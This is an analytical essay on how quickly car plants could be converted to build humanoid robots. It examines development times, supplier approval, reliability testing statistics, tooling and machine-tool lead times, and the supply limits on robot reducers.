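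China's government has decided that its carmakers already rely too much on simulation. *China drafts new rules for cars* (2026) describes a proposal, published on 10 October and open for comment until 10 November, that would make carmakers drive each new model at least 30,000 km in reliability tests and spend a full year testing it in heat and cold. A car averaging 60 km/h could cover the distance in three weeks of non-stop driving, so the year of weather testing is the larger obstacle. Those tests would have to run in the order cold, hot, cold. Zhu Yifang, an engineer at a Chinese automotive policy centre, told People's Daily that two large swings in temperature are more likely to expose hidden ageing faults, such as cracks, shrinkage and parts that stick.

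Some of that year would be required by rules rather than physics. 世界新聞網's *中國4部門徵求意見 整治「速成車」 將禁隱藏式門把手* reports that carmakers could use climate chambers or test out of season if the results were as good as those from real roads. They would still have to drive the car in any combination of conditions they couldn't reproduce, and the programme would have to last a year. IT之家's *工信部：坚决防范不合理创新设计和未经充分研发测试验证的汽车产品进入市场* reports that carmakers would also have to measure the working life of their batteries themselves instead of accepting a supplier's report.

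Physical tests can also waste time. Christian Hering, who once developed navigation software at a Volkswagen supplier, told Reuters that the carmaker required 25,000 km of road tests for even a slight software change. When he changed the colour of the trees on the map, the rule led to 75,000 km of driving because the system was for three markets. His account appears in Mwanaspoti's reprint of the Reuters investigation, *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*. It doesn't take superintelligence to see that such a test is unnecessary, but someone must have the authority to waive it.

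### How much of development time is thinking

The difference between Chinese and Western carmakers gives a rough measure of how much development time people could save without new physics. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* puts the time from concept to launch at about 24 months for China's new electric-car makers, and 40 to 50 months or more for other carmakers. The consultancy estimates where the savings come from, using company announcements, outside data and interviews with industry experts:

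| Change | Months saved | How it saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and development | 9–11 | More simulation and fewer prototypes |
| Separating software from hardware | 3–10 | Makers can fix and extend software after launch |
| Supply | 3–4 | More parts made in-house and less negotiation |
| Tooling | 1–4 | Earlier start and temporary moulds for test parts |
| Simpler products | 1–3 | Fewer components and more reuse |
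| Management | 1–3 | A few executives decide on the spot |

The savings add up to between 18 and 35 months, while the gap is only 16 to 26, so some of the savings must overlap. Testing is the largest saving. Chinese firms do 65% of their tests by simulation, compared with 40% to 50% elsewhere, and McKinsey estimates that making full use of virtual tests could halve the number of physical prototypes.

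Development time also depends on how teams coordinate. Yun Xu, a vice president of the Chinese brand Zeekr, told Reuters that the "old processes", in which departments wait their turn, would double or triple its development time. Zeekr's engineers in China hand their work to colleagues in Sweden each evening, so a project can advance for up to 20 hours a day. Another Chinese company, Chery, redesigned the steering, brakes and suspension of a car for European roads and began shipping it six weeks later. The engineer in charge thought a Western company would need well over a year.

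Better organisation explains only part of the gap. Chery's chief engineer for international brands told Reuters that employees of Chinese carmakers often work six 12-hour days a week, which is 1.8 times a standard 40-hour week. Electric cars also have fewer parts than petrol cars, and some Chinese firms do less testing. Toyota staff who worked with BYD were impressed by its speed but worried about long-term reliability. Chinese cars have consistently earned top marks in European crash tests, but those tests don't measure how a car ages.

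Foreign companies have managed similar times, which suggests that the methods can spread. Renault developed its new Twingo in 21 months, and Volkswagen took 24 for a car it created with the Chinese firm Xpeng, according to Carscoops (2026). Renault did the work in China, though, so this doesn't show that a team in Europe could be as fast. TechSpot reports that Renault's sister brand Dacia expects to develop its next small car in 16 months. Chinese industry bodies think AI could reduce the usual time in China from 24 months to 18, a speed-up factor of 1.33.

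These figures allow a rough estimate of the cognitive share. A typical Western project takes about 45 months, and the Chinese example suggests that better organisation, longer hours and fewer physical tests can remove 21 of them, or 47%. If thinking could shorten everything except a year of weather tests, the cognitive share would reach an upper limit of 33 months out of 45, or 73%, and the largest possible speed-up factor would be 3.75. For a Chinese project of 24 months, the share would be 50% and the factor 2, and for one of 18 months, 33% and 1.5. The true limits are lower, because engineers need time to build prototypes before they can test them, and toolmakers need time to make the dies. About half seems a fair guess for a traditional carmaker, and less for a fast one.

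A factory conversion can go faster if the product already exists. When a second plant starts making a robot that has passed its durability tests elsewhere, its engineers need only the process plans, layout, tool drawings and control code. Producing these is nearly all cognitive work, and a superintelligent planner might finish in days what now takes months. If the robot is new, the planner could still finish the drawings within days, but the owner would have to wait for the durability results or order the tools without them.

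## Finding and qualifying suppliers

A car plant buys most of its parts from firms that have built their production lines around those parts. A maker of fuel tanks or seat covers has little to offer a robot company, which needs gearboxes small enough for a wrist and sensors that measure the twist in a joint. Even a supplier with the right skills needs new approval, because carmakers approve each part together with the tools and site that produce it. According to *Tools of product quality planning in the production part approval process* (Rudolf and Roszak, 2022), a supplier must seek fresh approval for a new part, a changed design or material, a move to another site, or a restart after more than 12 months without production.

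Suppliers can prepare their parts at the same time, but the production line can't run until the last essential part arrives. Suppose a robot has 1,000 purchased parts, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all of them are ready on time is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising each part's chance to 99.99% would raise the overall chance to about 90%. A superintelligent coordinator could therefore save a lot of time by identifying the few suppliers about to fall behind and helping them early.

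### Choosing a supplier

Buyers first search for firms that might be able to make the part. According to its supplier manual, the truck maker Volvo Group signs a confidentiality agreement with a supplier and evaluates it briefly before requesting a quotation, then conducts a fuller evaluation and audits.

The chosen supplier then follows advanced product quality planning (APQP), a method published by the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body. Its five phases are planning, product design, process design, validation, and correction after launch. Manuals present them in sequence, but Rockwell Automation notes that they overlap in practice. During these phases the supplier lists the ways the part or process could fail, rates how serious each failure would be, and writes a control plan that sets out what workers will measure, how often, and what they will do if a measurement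 is outside its limits.

The third edition of the APQP manual made choosing a supplier more formal. Liuzzi (2024), in *Advanced Product Quality Planning & Control Plans in the Automotive Industry*, lists the manual's criteria for a high-risk supplier, including a firm new to the buyer, a new site, a new technology and the lack of a recognised quality certificate. Several of these criteria would apply in a conversion from cars to robots, so a buyer who followed the manual would add checks.

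Certification rules that took effect in January 2025 require a factory to send its auditors certain information 30 days before an audit for the industry's main quality standard, Liuzzi explains. If the auditors find a major fault, the factory has 15 days to explain its cause and 60 to show that the correction works. An AI system could write the explanation in minutes, but the 30-day notice period would remain unless the industry changed the rule.

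### From trial batch to approval

Carmakers use the production part approval process (PPAP) to check that a supplier can make a part correctly and in quantity. The supplier makes a trial batch and submits up to 18 kinds of evidence, such as drawings, test results and sample parts. Rudolf and Roszak give the standard minimum as 300 consecutive parts, made over one to eight hours of production. Customers can agree to a smaller batch if the part is expensive or the volume is low.

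Before measuring the batch, the supplier has to check its gauges. Huf Group, a maker of car locks, describes the procedure in *Ford Motor Company Customer-Specific Requirements* (2025), which passes Ford's rules on to Huf's own suppliers. Three people each measure the same ten parts three times, giving 90 measurements. Differences between readings of the same part show the gauge's error. An error below 10% of the tolerance is acceptable and one above 30% is not.

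Next comes a capability study, which estimates how reliably the process stays within the tolerance. The supplier takes at least 25 groups of five consecutive parts, spread across a run of 300 or more, and calculates

Ppk = (distance from the average to the nearest limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

Ford wants a Ppk above 1.67, so the nearest tolerance limit must lie at least five standard deviations from the average. For a shaft whose diameter may vary by 0.010 mm either way, the standard deviation must be below 0.002 mm even if the process is perfectly centred. The sample of parts must include every tool, mould cavity and shift, and the expected changes in factory conditions. A supplier that runs three shifts therefore needs about a day to collect it, however fast its machines are.

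The supplier also has to show in a production run that it can meet the planned rate. General Motors' *Run at Rate (GP-9)* (2008) sets the default length of this run at one day's contracted hours, with a minimum of four hours. Ford splits its approval into phases, so a supplier can first prove one production stream, such as a single moulding machine, and the others later.

The customer then approves the part, rejects it, or grants interim approval. Interim approval lets the supplier ship a limited number of parts, or ship for a limited time, while it fixes a known problem.

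### Which steps thinking could shorten

The compulsory production runs take days at most, so they explain little of the time that qualification takes:

| Step | Main source of delay | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Search, vetting and quotation | Cognitive | No minimum |
| Contracts and certification | Permission | 30 days' notice for an audit |
| Gauge study | Physical | 90 measurements |
| Trial batch and capability study | Physical | 300 parts, 1 to 8 hours |
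| Run at rate | Physical | 1 day, or at least 4 hours |
| Approval documents | Cognitive | 1 to 5 weeks at one supplier |
| Life tests | Physical | Depends on the part's required life |
| Shipping samples | Transport | Depends on distance and mode |

The figure for documents comes from *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview* by Gore, a materials company that promises customers the simplest set in a week and fuller sets in three to five weeks. An AI system with access to the measurements could compile either almost at once. It could also prevent many rejections, since Rudolf and Roszak trace most errors in PPAP submissions to misunderstandings about what the customer wants. A customer may reject a good part because the supplier used the wrong form.

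These delays can add up along the supply chain, because a direct supplier also requires PPAP from its own suppliers. If three firms in a chain each spend four weeks on documents, and each waits for the one before, the paperwork takes 12 weeks. Faster paperwork would recover nearly all of that time, but the firms would still have to make and ship samples at each stage, and a fault found at the last stage could send them back to the first. *Production part approval process evaluation* (Rydström and Viström, 2019) studied a large Swedish manufacturer that focused on its PPAP after delays and rising costs in new products.

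Carmakers can also change their own rules. Ford revised its conditions for interim approval in September 2024, according to IATF Global Oversight (2024), which publishes carmakers' requirements. Ford updated its approval requirements again in February 2025. A carmaker in a hurry could waive notice periods and accept electronic evidence, but it would still have to find out whether the parts last.

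### How many parts a life test needs

A trial batch of 300 parts shows whether they have the right dimensions when new. To find out whether they last, engineers run a sample for the required life and count the failures. If the reliability R is the share of all parts that would survive this test, the chance that n randomly chosen parts all survive is R^n. At 90% reliability, 22 parts would all survive about 10% of the time, so testing 22 parts with no failures gives 90% confidence that the reliability is at least 90%.

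For confidence C, the chance of a misleading clean run must be no more than 1 − C. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C gives the formula that Quality Digest calls the success run theorem:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Parts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 90% | 45 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

Demonstrating reliability takes fewer tests when the population is small. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) calculates the reduction for nuclear weapons, which exist in small stockpiles. To show 95% reliability with 90% confidence, testers need 37 items from a stockpile of 100, instead of the 45 they would need from a very large population. A supplier that plans to make millions of gearboxes would therefore save almost no tests.

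Even 299 tests without a failure are weak evidence for a part that appears many times in one product. If a robot has 40 reducers (the gearboxes in its joints) and each has an independent 99% chance of surviving for a year, only 67% of robots will get through the year without a reducer failure. To raise that share to 99%, each reducer would need a reliability of about 99.975%. To show this by counting survivors, a manufacturer would have to test 11,923 reducers and see no failures. Manufacturers don't qualify ordinary parts this way, so they already depend on other kinds of knowledge.

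### Testing fewer parts

*Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) develops the Bayesian version of the theorem, which lets engineers count what they already know as evidence. They assign a probability to each possible value of R before testing and update these probabilities after every test. A vague starting belief saves almost no tests. An engineer who considers every reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely needs 298 clean tests instead of 299. One who is certain that R is at least 98%, but considers every value above that equally likely, still needs 293.

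Specific evidence helps much more. If engineers have already run 200 tests without a failure on a nearly identical part, they need only 99 more if they count the earlier tests in full, which assumes that both parts fail for the same reasons and equally often. A superintelligent engineer's forecast of wear could also replace hundreds of tests, but only after many earlier forecasts had proved right.

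Engineers can also trade the number of parts against the length of the test. They commonly describe failures with the Weibull distribution, in which a number β gives the pattern of failure over time. If β is 1, an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. A higher β means that the risk grows as the part wears. If L is the length of the test divided by the required life, the sample size becomes

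n = ln(1 − C) / (L^β × ln(R))

CRGraph's *Life Time Tests* describes this extension of the success run to different test lengths. For a robot hand that must last 5,000 hours, showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence would take:

| Length of test | Hands needed if β = 2 | Hands needed if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours (14 months) | 75 | 38 |
| 5,000 hours (7 months) | 299 | 299 |
| 2,500 hours (3.5 months) | 1,193 | 2,385 |
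| 500 hours (3 weeks) | 29,808 | 298,073 |

Tesla's planned line at Fremont would need 40,000 hands a week, so 29,808 hands is less than a week's output for a finished line. But engineers would want the result before that line existed, and they would need test stands for all the hands. Reliability Analytics warns that the method works only if β is right. If engineers test 75 hands for 10,000 hours assuming β is 2, but it is really 1, they have shown only 98% reliability. A three-week test could also miss a type of damage that doesn't begin until the third month.

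Accelerated life testing instead shortens the test by making parts wear out sooner. Besides heating parts in an oven, engineers can use vibration, heavier loads or faster cycles, provided that the harsher conditions cause the same kind of damage as normal use. If a gearbox normally fails because its lubricant slowly breaks down, doubling the load might break a tooth first, and engineers wouldn't learn how long the lubricant lasts.

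In-line measurement, in which sensors measure parts as they leave the machine, can replace some counting of failures because it shows how close a part came to failing, not just whether it passed. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a Ppk of 1.67 implies that fewer than one part in a million falls outside its limits. Confirming that by counting failures would take about three million parts, but Ford's capability study uses 125 measurements. The estimate depends on the process staying stable and on the bell curve holding far beyond the range of the measured parts.

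A supplier that measures every part can remove the bad ones without estimating how many there are, but it still has to allow for errors in the gauge. In an example from Huf Group, a dimension may lie between 560 and 640 micrometres and the gauge error is 20% of that range, so the supplier accepts only readings from 568 to 632. Some properties can't be checked this way because the test destroys the part. For heat-treated components, Ford requires such tests on at least nine parts from the places where the treatment varies most. To predict a part's life from a measurement, engineers would also have to learn how the two are related by observing parts until they fail.

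### Shipping first and fixing faults later

If a superintelligent planner judged that waiting for certainty would take too long, it could ship parts while the life tests continued, monitor the robots in use and replace whatever failed. Carmakers already do this in a limited way, through interim approval and through "safe launch" programmes, which add checks to early production.

There is a good economic argument for going further. Suppose the seven-month hand test is the only thing holding up a line that could make 20,000 robots a week. If the company skips the test, it will be about 600,000 robots ahead at any later date. If the hands have a fault that appears after seven months of continuous work, the company will by then have about 600,000 robots to repair, the same number it gained. On these simplified assumptions, skipping the test pays unless the probability of a fault times the cost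 of repairing a robot exceeds what the robot is worth.

Car recalls show how large that cost can be. In 2021 General Motors recalled about 140,000 Chevrolet Bolt electric cars because defects in the battery cells could start fires. LG, which supplied the batteries, agreed to pay up to $1.9 billion, or about $13,600 a car. A manufacturer could survive that cost, and might accept it if speed mattered enough.

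The fault in Takata's airbags developed more slowly and did far more harm. The chemical that inflated them broke down over years of heat and moisture, and some airbags exploded and threw metal at drivers and passengers. The explosions killed more than two dozen people in the United States, where carmakers recalled about 67 million of the airbags, and Takata went bankrupt. Shipping first therefore makes more sense for a finger gear in a parcel-sorting robot than for a battery or a joint that holds a heavy load above someone's head.

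Replacement parts may also be scarce. The kind of humanoid that Denain and Rivière describe has six planetary reducers, so replacing all six in 600,000 robots would take 3.6 million reducers. They estimate that the world makes about 3 million a year.

### Approval does not create capacity

The production part approval process (PPAP) can show that a supplier's line is able to make a certain number of good parts a day, but it doesn't reserve those parts for one customer or increase the line's capacity. Ten robot companies could approve the same gearbox maker without increasing world gearbox output. The advanced product quality planning (APQP) checklist for new suppliers includes a capacity plan, according to the certification body DQS, so a buyer should at least learn of a shortage early.

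Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids the world could build each year if their makers took the entire present output of a given component:

| Component | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
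| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The real limits are lower, because other industries also need these parts. Ordinary components such as cameras and bearings are no obstacle. For example, a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of the cameras made each year. Complex hands would make the shortage of reducers worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (powered joints) per hand, and Denain and Rivière think that hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers in a robot. Existing factories may not be able to make enough of the tiny reducers that fingers need.

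Better design could allow more robots to be built from the same supply of reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal and 12 million strain wave reducers a year, and the robot in these estimates uses 6, 4 and 12 of them, respectively. If a superintelligent designer could make the three types fully interchangeable, the 17 million reducers would be enough for about 770,000 robots, roughly 55% more than without interchange. The real gain would be smaller because the types differ in size and in the loads they can carry. A robot with fewer geared joints could allow a larger gain, but its designers would have to test it again.

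Going much further requires more factories. On current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think output could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times if demand for robots suddenly surged, and they base their estimate of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 on that growth. Reducers need micrometre precision, but unlike chips they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese makers are already investing heavily. Making a million robots a month, as in AI 2027, would take 24 times the present output of planetary reducers.

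Superintelligent planning might make reducer output grow sooner. It could also get more from existing lines by reducing breakdowns, slow running and scrap. A line that loses 10% to each of these delivers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of its potential output. Eliminating all three losses would raise output by 37%.

The first company to convert a plant could also outbid other buyers for existing reducers. Later companies would have to wait for new reducer lines, and the makers of those lines would have to order gear-cutting and grinding machines, perhaps from toolmakers with full order books. Each new line would then need its own approval. Ford requires a new PPAP submission whenever a supplier adds production equipment, or when Ford's needs exceed the capacity the supplier has already proved.

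## Making the dies, machines and automation cells

Once engineers release the drawings, the plant orders its equipment. Toolmakers make the dies and moulds that shape parts, machine builders supply mills, grinders and presses, and integrators combine robot arms, grippers and conveyors into automated cells. A plant may wait months for something its maker could build in weeks. How much time a superintelligent planner could save depends on whether orders wait because shops are badly organised or because they are full.

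### One mould from order to approval

A stamping die presses sheet metal into shape. An injection mould is a pair of metal blocks that close around a cavity, which a machine fills with molten plastic. A humanoid robot has nothing like a car's body panels, so its maker would probably need more moulds than large dies.

ZetarMold, a mould maker with a factory in Shanghai, takes 15 to 20 working days to get a first sample from a simple single-cavity steel mould. Sliding pieces, which form features such as side holes, add 5 to 10 days, and each extra cavity adds 5 to 7. A mould for bonding a soft layer to a hard core, which a robot's fingertip might need, takes 30 to 45 days. WunderMold, another moulding company, says complex production moulds take six weeks or more. Buyers often hear quotes of 8 to 12 weeks.

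One example is a steel mould for a robot's chest cover, half a metre square and 10 cm deep. Its machining and furnace times below are rough calculations.

| Step | Touch time | Queue time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Depends on the number of revisions | Waiting for the buyer's answers |
| Steel supply | None at the toolmaker | A couple of days, including transport |
| Rough machining | 4 hours for each half | Waiting for a free milling machine |
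| Heat treatment | 1 to 3 days | Waiting for a full furnace load |
| Finishing | 8 hours for each half | Waiting for a free milling machine |
| Assembly and tryout | Days for each round | Waiting for a moulding machine and the buyer's verdict |

The figure for steel delivery time comes from Fictiv, a manufacturing service. Fictiv orders the steel while programmers are still writing the cutting instructions, and it advises buying blocks already cut to size, which saves days of grinding.

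To rough out the cavity, a milling machine has to remove 25 litres of steel, or nearly 200 kg. At 100 cubic centimetres a minute, this takes just over four hours. A ball-shaped cutter then finishes the surface in parallel lines. If the lines are 0.3 mm apart and the surface, with its sides, covers 0.45 square metres, the cutter travels 1.5 km. At 3 metres a minute, that takes a little over eight hours. Between the lines it leaves ridges of height

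h = s² / (8R)

where s is the spacing and R the radius of the cutter. With a radius of 5 mm, the ridges are about 0.002 mm high. Doubling the spacing would halve the cutting time but make the ridges four times as high, and someone would have to polish them off.

By a standard rule for carbide tools, a cutter's life falls with roughly the fourth power of cutting speed, so cutting 20% faster wears it out in about half the time. A buyer in a hurry can pay for more cutters, but only up to the speed at which the edge fails partway through a pass.

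Heat treatment is harder to rush. Rough machining leaves stresses in the steel that would later bend it, so toolmakers heat the block to about 600°C and let it cool slowly. A common rule is an hour at full temperature for every 25 mm of thickness, or eight hours for a 200 mm block. Hardening takes further rounds of heating and cooling. Heating the block too quickly makes the outside expand before the inside, which can crack the steel.

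Large stamping dies usually begin as iron castings, which need time to solidify. That time rises with the square of the casting's thickness, so a wall twice as thick takes four times as long. A good designer can shorten it by using thin walls and ribs, but can't change how iron conducts heat. MachineMFG's *Automotive Stamping Dies* calls the casting and machining cycle "inflexible" and advises engineers to finish the structural drawings early to leave time for it.

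In the chest-cover example, cutting and heat treatment take at most about four days of continuous work. A simple steel mould takes three to four weeks, so design, polishing, assembly, trials and waiting must account for most of that time.

Design can take far longer than its cost suggests. Abis Mould's *How Much Does A Metal Stamping Die Cost?* attributes only 5% to 15% of a die's price to design and engineering. But in an illustrative case from the trade magazine The Fabricator, a customer ignores the toolmaker's advice to make a part's corners rounder. By the time the customer gives in, the shop has spent 65% of its design and building time on engineering, and it finishes six weeks late. A superintelligent engineer might have convinced the customer on the first day.

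Tryout takes time because correcting a fault in one place often causes another. Hammett, Geddes and colleagues, who worked with Ford and General Motors, report that dies for medium to complex car-body parts often go through too many rounds of rework because engineers struggle to find one set of changes that corrects every faulty dimension, and buyers apply their approval rules inconsistently. Better predictions of how metal springs back could remove most of these rounds, and buyers could stop rejecting parts for errors that don't matter. The toolmaker would still have to make and measure at least one set of real parts.

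### Machine tools and robot cells

A machine tool goes through similar steps on a larger scale. Its builder casts an iron frame, relieves the stress in it and grinds or scrapes the sliding surfaces until they are flat to within micrometres. Fitters then add a spindle, guides, motors and a controller, many of them from specialist suppliers, and test the machine by cutting sample parts. Touch time for a standard model is probably only weeks, especially if the builder keeps finished frames in stock. If the buyer waits longer than that, most of the wait is queue time, either for a place in the builder's schedule or for a missing component such as a spindle.

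Building a robot cell is mostly assembly and programming. The arm is a catalogue item, so any wait for it is queue time or transport. Grippers and fixtures are custom-made and can take longer than the arm. At one bearing manufacturer, making a 24-part fixture by conventional machining took 8 to 10 weeks, according to Omni3D's *How to Reduce Custom Tooling Lead Times* (2026). Integrators usually assemble and test the cell in their own hall, then take it apart and ship it to the factory for reassembly. A planner could shorten the programming and remove mistakes, but crews would still have to do the physical assembly.

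### Little's law

The relation between an order's waiting time and the amount of work in a shop is called Little's law:

lead time = work in process / throughput

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) illustrates the law with a wine rack that holds about 160 bottles on average. Its owner buys eight bottles a month, so a bottle stays there for an average of 160/8, or 20 months. She can calculate this without having recorded when she drank any of them. Baudin (2011) applies the same reasoning to a factory floor, where an observer can estimate lead time by counting parts and watching how fast workers use them. The law gives only an average and assumes a steady state.

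Suppose a tool shop has 20 dies in process and finishes two a week. It has to quote a lead time of ten weeks, even if each die needs only three weeks of work, because the die spends the other seven waiting. If the shop kept only six dies in process and still finished two a week, each would take three weeks, with no waiting.

Work can pile up because jobs arrive irregularly and vary in length, even when the shop has enough capacity overall. For a single machine, an approximation named after the mathematician John Kingman gives the average wait:

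wait ≈ u / (1 − u) × v × t

Here u is the share of time the machine is busy, t is the average length of a job, and v measures how irregular the arrivals and job lengths are. If a milling machine is busy 90% of the time, jobs take two days and v is 1, which describes fairly random conditions, the average wait is 18 days. Better coordination that reduced v to 0.25 would cut the wait to 4.5 days without any new equipment.

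Tool shops seem to have plenty of this avoidable waiting. Boos, Salmen and colleagues report in *Tooling 4.0* that German toolmakers ran their milling machines 38% longer in 2015 than in 2004, but lead times improved only slightly. Dies and moulds sat idle between steps because shops coordinated the work poorly. Even after the increase, the machines ran for only 3,547 hours a year, or about 40% of the time.

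The causes are mostly planning problems. *Erfolgreich Planen im Werkzeugbau* (Boos, Pitsch and colleagues, 2015), which draws on more than 1,000 data sets from tool shops, describes rush repairs, late changes by customers and foremen who keep reshuffling the work. Designers met their internal deadlines 57% of the time, compared with 78% for machining and 88% for assembly and tryout, so later departments often had to make up for design delays.

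Industrial Production's *Networked Manufacturing Platform for Toolmaking* describes how a firm called Escha modernised its toolroom. By the company's figures, productive machine hours rose by more than 70%, machining times fell by about 30%, and the share of orders delivered on time rose from 55% to 88%. Escha modernised its equipment as well as its planning, so scheduling doesn't explain the whole gain. If the shop with 20 dies got 70% more output from its slowest step, it would finish 3.4 dies a week and could quote a lead time of six weeks instead of ten.

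Planning can't help as much when the shop has more orders than it can fill. The manager could keep only six of the 20 dies on the floor and hold off on starting the other 14. Each die would then spend three weeks in production, but the last customer would still wait ten weeks from placing the order.

### One buyer and all buyers

A single buyer can avoid that wait by moving to the front of the queue. In the example, a favoured buyer would get its die in three weeks instead of ten. The 14 dies that the shop would have finished between those dates would each be delayed by half a week, so the other buyers would lose a total of seven weeks (14 × 0.5), the same amount that the favoured buyer gains.

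Tool shops don't always let a customer skip the queue. Boos, Pitsch and colleagues found that most shops handle orders first come, first served, and that the well-run ones refuse to move a job forward even when it is late. Most of these well-run shops send work to partner shops instead. A government or a rich company could probably still buy priority, or pay another customer to give up its place. A superintelligent planner would be good at finding such deals, which might remove nearly all the queue time for one factory.

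If every buyer has the same priority, none of them gains anything. Suppose hundreds of car plants convert at once and orders at the shop rise from two dies a week to ten, while the shop still finishes two. After six months, the backlog would have grown from 20 dies to 228, which would take more than two years to clear. Each buyer's AI could bid for the best place in the queue, but that wouldn't increase the shop's output.

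The backlog of machine-tool orders was already growing in 2026. JMTBA's *The Current Condition of the Japanese Machine Tool Industry* (2026), a monthly report by Japan's machine-tool builders' association, gives enough data to apply Little's law to the whole industry. Unfilled orders were ¥757 billion at the end of 2025, or 5.6 months of sales at that year's rate. By the end of July 2026 they were ¥1,009 billion, or 7.1 months at the average rate since January. Orders in those seven months were 38% higher than a year earlier, while sales were only 5% higher.

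These are industry averages, and some customers may have asked for late delivery, so a builder's quote for a particular machine could differ. The averages still show how sensitive the wait is to a surge in orders. If retooling doubled July's orders to ¥386 billion a month and builders kept selling ¥150 billion a month, as they did in July, the backlog after a year would take more than 25 months to clear.

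Demand for machine tools stayed high in the autumn. Japanese orders in October were 42.5% higher than a year earlier, though lower than in September, according to RTTNews' *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026). American Machinist's *Machine Tool Orders Topped $1B in September* (2026) reports that US buyers ordered a record $1.007 billion of equipment in September, twice as much as a year earlier. A large trade show added to the total. The industry association suggested that capacity limits might be pushing buyers towards whichever machine they could get soonest.

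Makers of other equipment compete for some of the same castings, bearings and skilled workers. Quality Magazine's *US Machinery Orders Outstripping Shipments. What Happens Next?* (2026) puts the gap between American machinery orders and shipments at nearly $3.9 billion in March, mainly because of demand for chip-making equipment. Fakti.bg's *German industry sets new record for orders* (2026) reports that German makers of capital goods had enough unfilled orders in September to keep them busy for 12.6 months. But capital goods include much more than factory equipment, and not every German firm was fully booked. dpa-AFX's *Maschinenbau nach zehn Monaten mit mehr Aufträgen* (2026) reports that the country's machine builders expected 2026 to be their fourth year of falling output.

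### Adding toolmaking capacity

The quickest way to add capacity is to use existing machines for more hours. A milling machine that runs 3,547 hours a year could in principle run twice as long if workers loaded it in the evening and left it cutting overnight. AI-directed workers could help with tasks such as loading, measuring and assembly, which people could learn from step-by-step instructions. The shop would also need enough furnaces, polishers and tryout presses to keep the extra dies from queuing at those steps.

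Some builders may also have spare capacity. According to JMTBA, Japanese firms produced about 455,000 tons of metal-cutting machines in 2018 and 304,000 tons in 2025, with nearly as many employees. Weight is a crude measure, since modern machines may do more per ton, and firms may have closed or converted some of the old lines. Still, the drop suggests that output could rise by perhaps a third or more before builders needed many new factories. In July 2026, monthly sales were already 25% higher than a year earlier.

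Beyond that, builders need more machine tools to make machine tools, so they must choose between delivering machines to customers and keeping some to expand their own plants. Suppose that the industry's equipment could produce its own equivalent in a year, that builders keep a quarter of their output, and that each new machine starts work at once. Customers initially get 25% fewer machines. Deliveries return to their old level after about 14 months, and after a little over two years total deliveries catch up with what they would have been if builders had kept none. Keeping machines therefore reduces the number of plants that can be converted within a year, but clearly increases the number that can be converted within five.

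A better planner could shorten this process by choosing which shortages to relieve first. For example, if machine builders lack only spindles, giving the spindle makers more grinding machines could let the builders finish hundreds of nearly complete machines. But new toolmaking lines also need buildings, castings and skilled fitters. The United States faced the same circular problem during the machine-tool shortage of 1940–42.

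### Designing around long-lead equipment

A superintelligent planner could redesign the product and the line to avoid any of the usual equipment that has a long order queue, though this would raise costs or reduce quality or output.

The most obvious method is to reuse machines. A car plant may already have presses, injection moulding machines and hundreds of robot arms. Engineers can fit a moulding machine with a new mould and give a robot arm a new gripper and program, so the plant only has to buy tooling and doesn't have to wait for new machines. This could work for plastic covers, sheet-metal brackets and many assembly steps. But a press built for car doors uses far more space and energy than it takes to stamp a hand-sized bracket, and worn machines may not hold the tolerances that a finger joint needs.

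Soft tooling is made from materials that are easier to cut, so it is faster to make but wears out sooner. AK Stamping says in *State Of The Art Processes* that it can make simple prototype dies in three to five days, but each lasts only about 1,000 strikes. For a part that needs one strike per robot, a line making 500 robots a week would wear out a die every two weeks. At the 20,000 robots a week planned for Fremont, it would wear out 20 dies a week. By Little's law, the toolmaker would have 12 to 20 replacements in process on average for that one part.

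Aluminium moulds are a less extreme compromise. ZetarMold can produce sample parts from one in 7 to 10 working days, half the time it needs for the same mould in steel, because aluminium cuts three to five times faster and needs no heat treatment. Stratasys, a maker of 3D printers, recommends aluminium for low volumes and notes that hardened steel moulds can produce more than a million parts. One hardened mould could last about a year on a line making a million robots a year, if it could run fast enough. If an aluminium mould lasted 10,000 parts, the line would use up a hundred a year. Moulds for covers and grips could be made from either material, so a company could start with aluminium and change to steel later.

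The planner could also avoid complicated moulds. By ZetarMold's figures, a four-cavity steel mould takes 30 to 41 working days. Four shops could each make a single-cavity copy in 15 to 20 days, and the plant would get the same output by running four moulding machines instead of one. This would save one buyer three or four weeks, but if every buyer did it, they would order four times as many moulds and make the queues longer.

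3D printing works best for equipment that the plant needs in small numbers, such as fixtures, because slow printing then hardly affects the plant's output. Omni3D, which sells the printers, reports that the bearing manufacturer's fixture took one week to print instead of 8 to 10 weeks to machine, and that a redesign cut it from 24 parts to 12. Printed plastic is less stiff than steel and wears sooner, which matters less for a fixture that holds a cover during assembly than for one that clamps metal under a milling cutter.

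For metal parts such as joint housings and limb frames, the plant could do without dies and cut each part from a solid block on a standard machining centre. This is especially useful while the product is still changing, because engineers can change the design by loading a new program. But machining is much slower than die casting. If a housing takes 30 minutes to cut, making 20,000 a week requires 60 machines running without a break. A die-casting machine with a 45-second cycle would need about 250 hours to make the same number, so two machines could make them in a week. If each robot had 50 such parts, making 20,000 robots a week would take nearly 3,000 machining centres, close to the 3,471 machines of all kinds that American buyers ordered in their record September.

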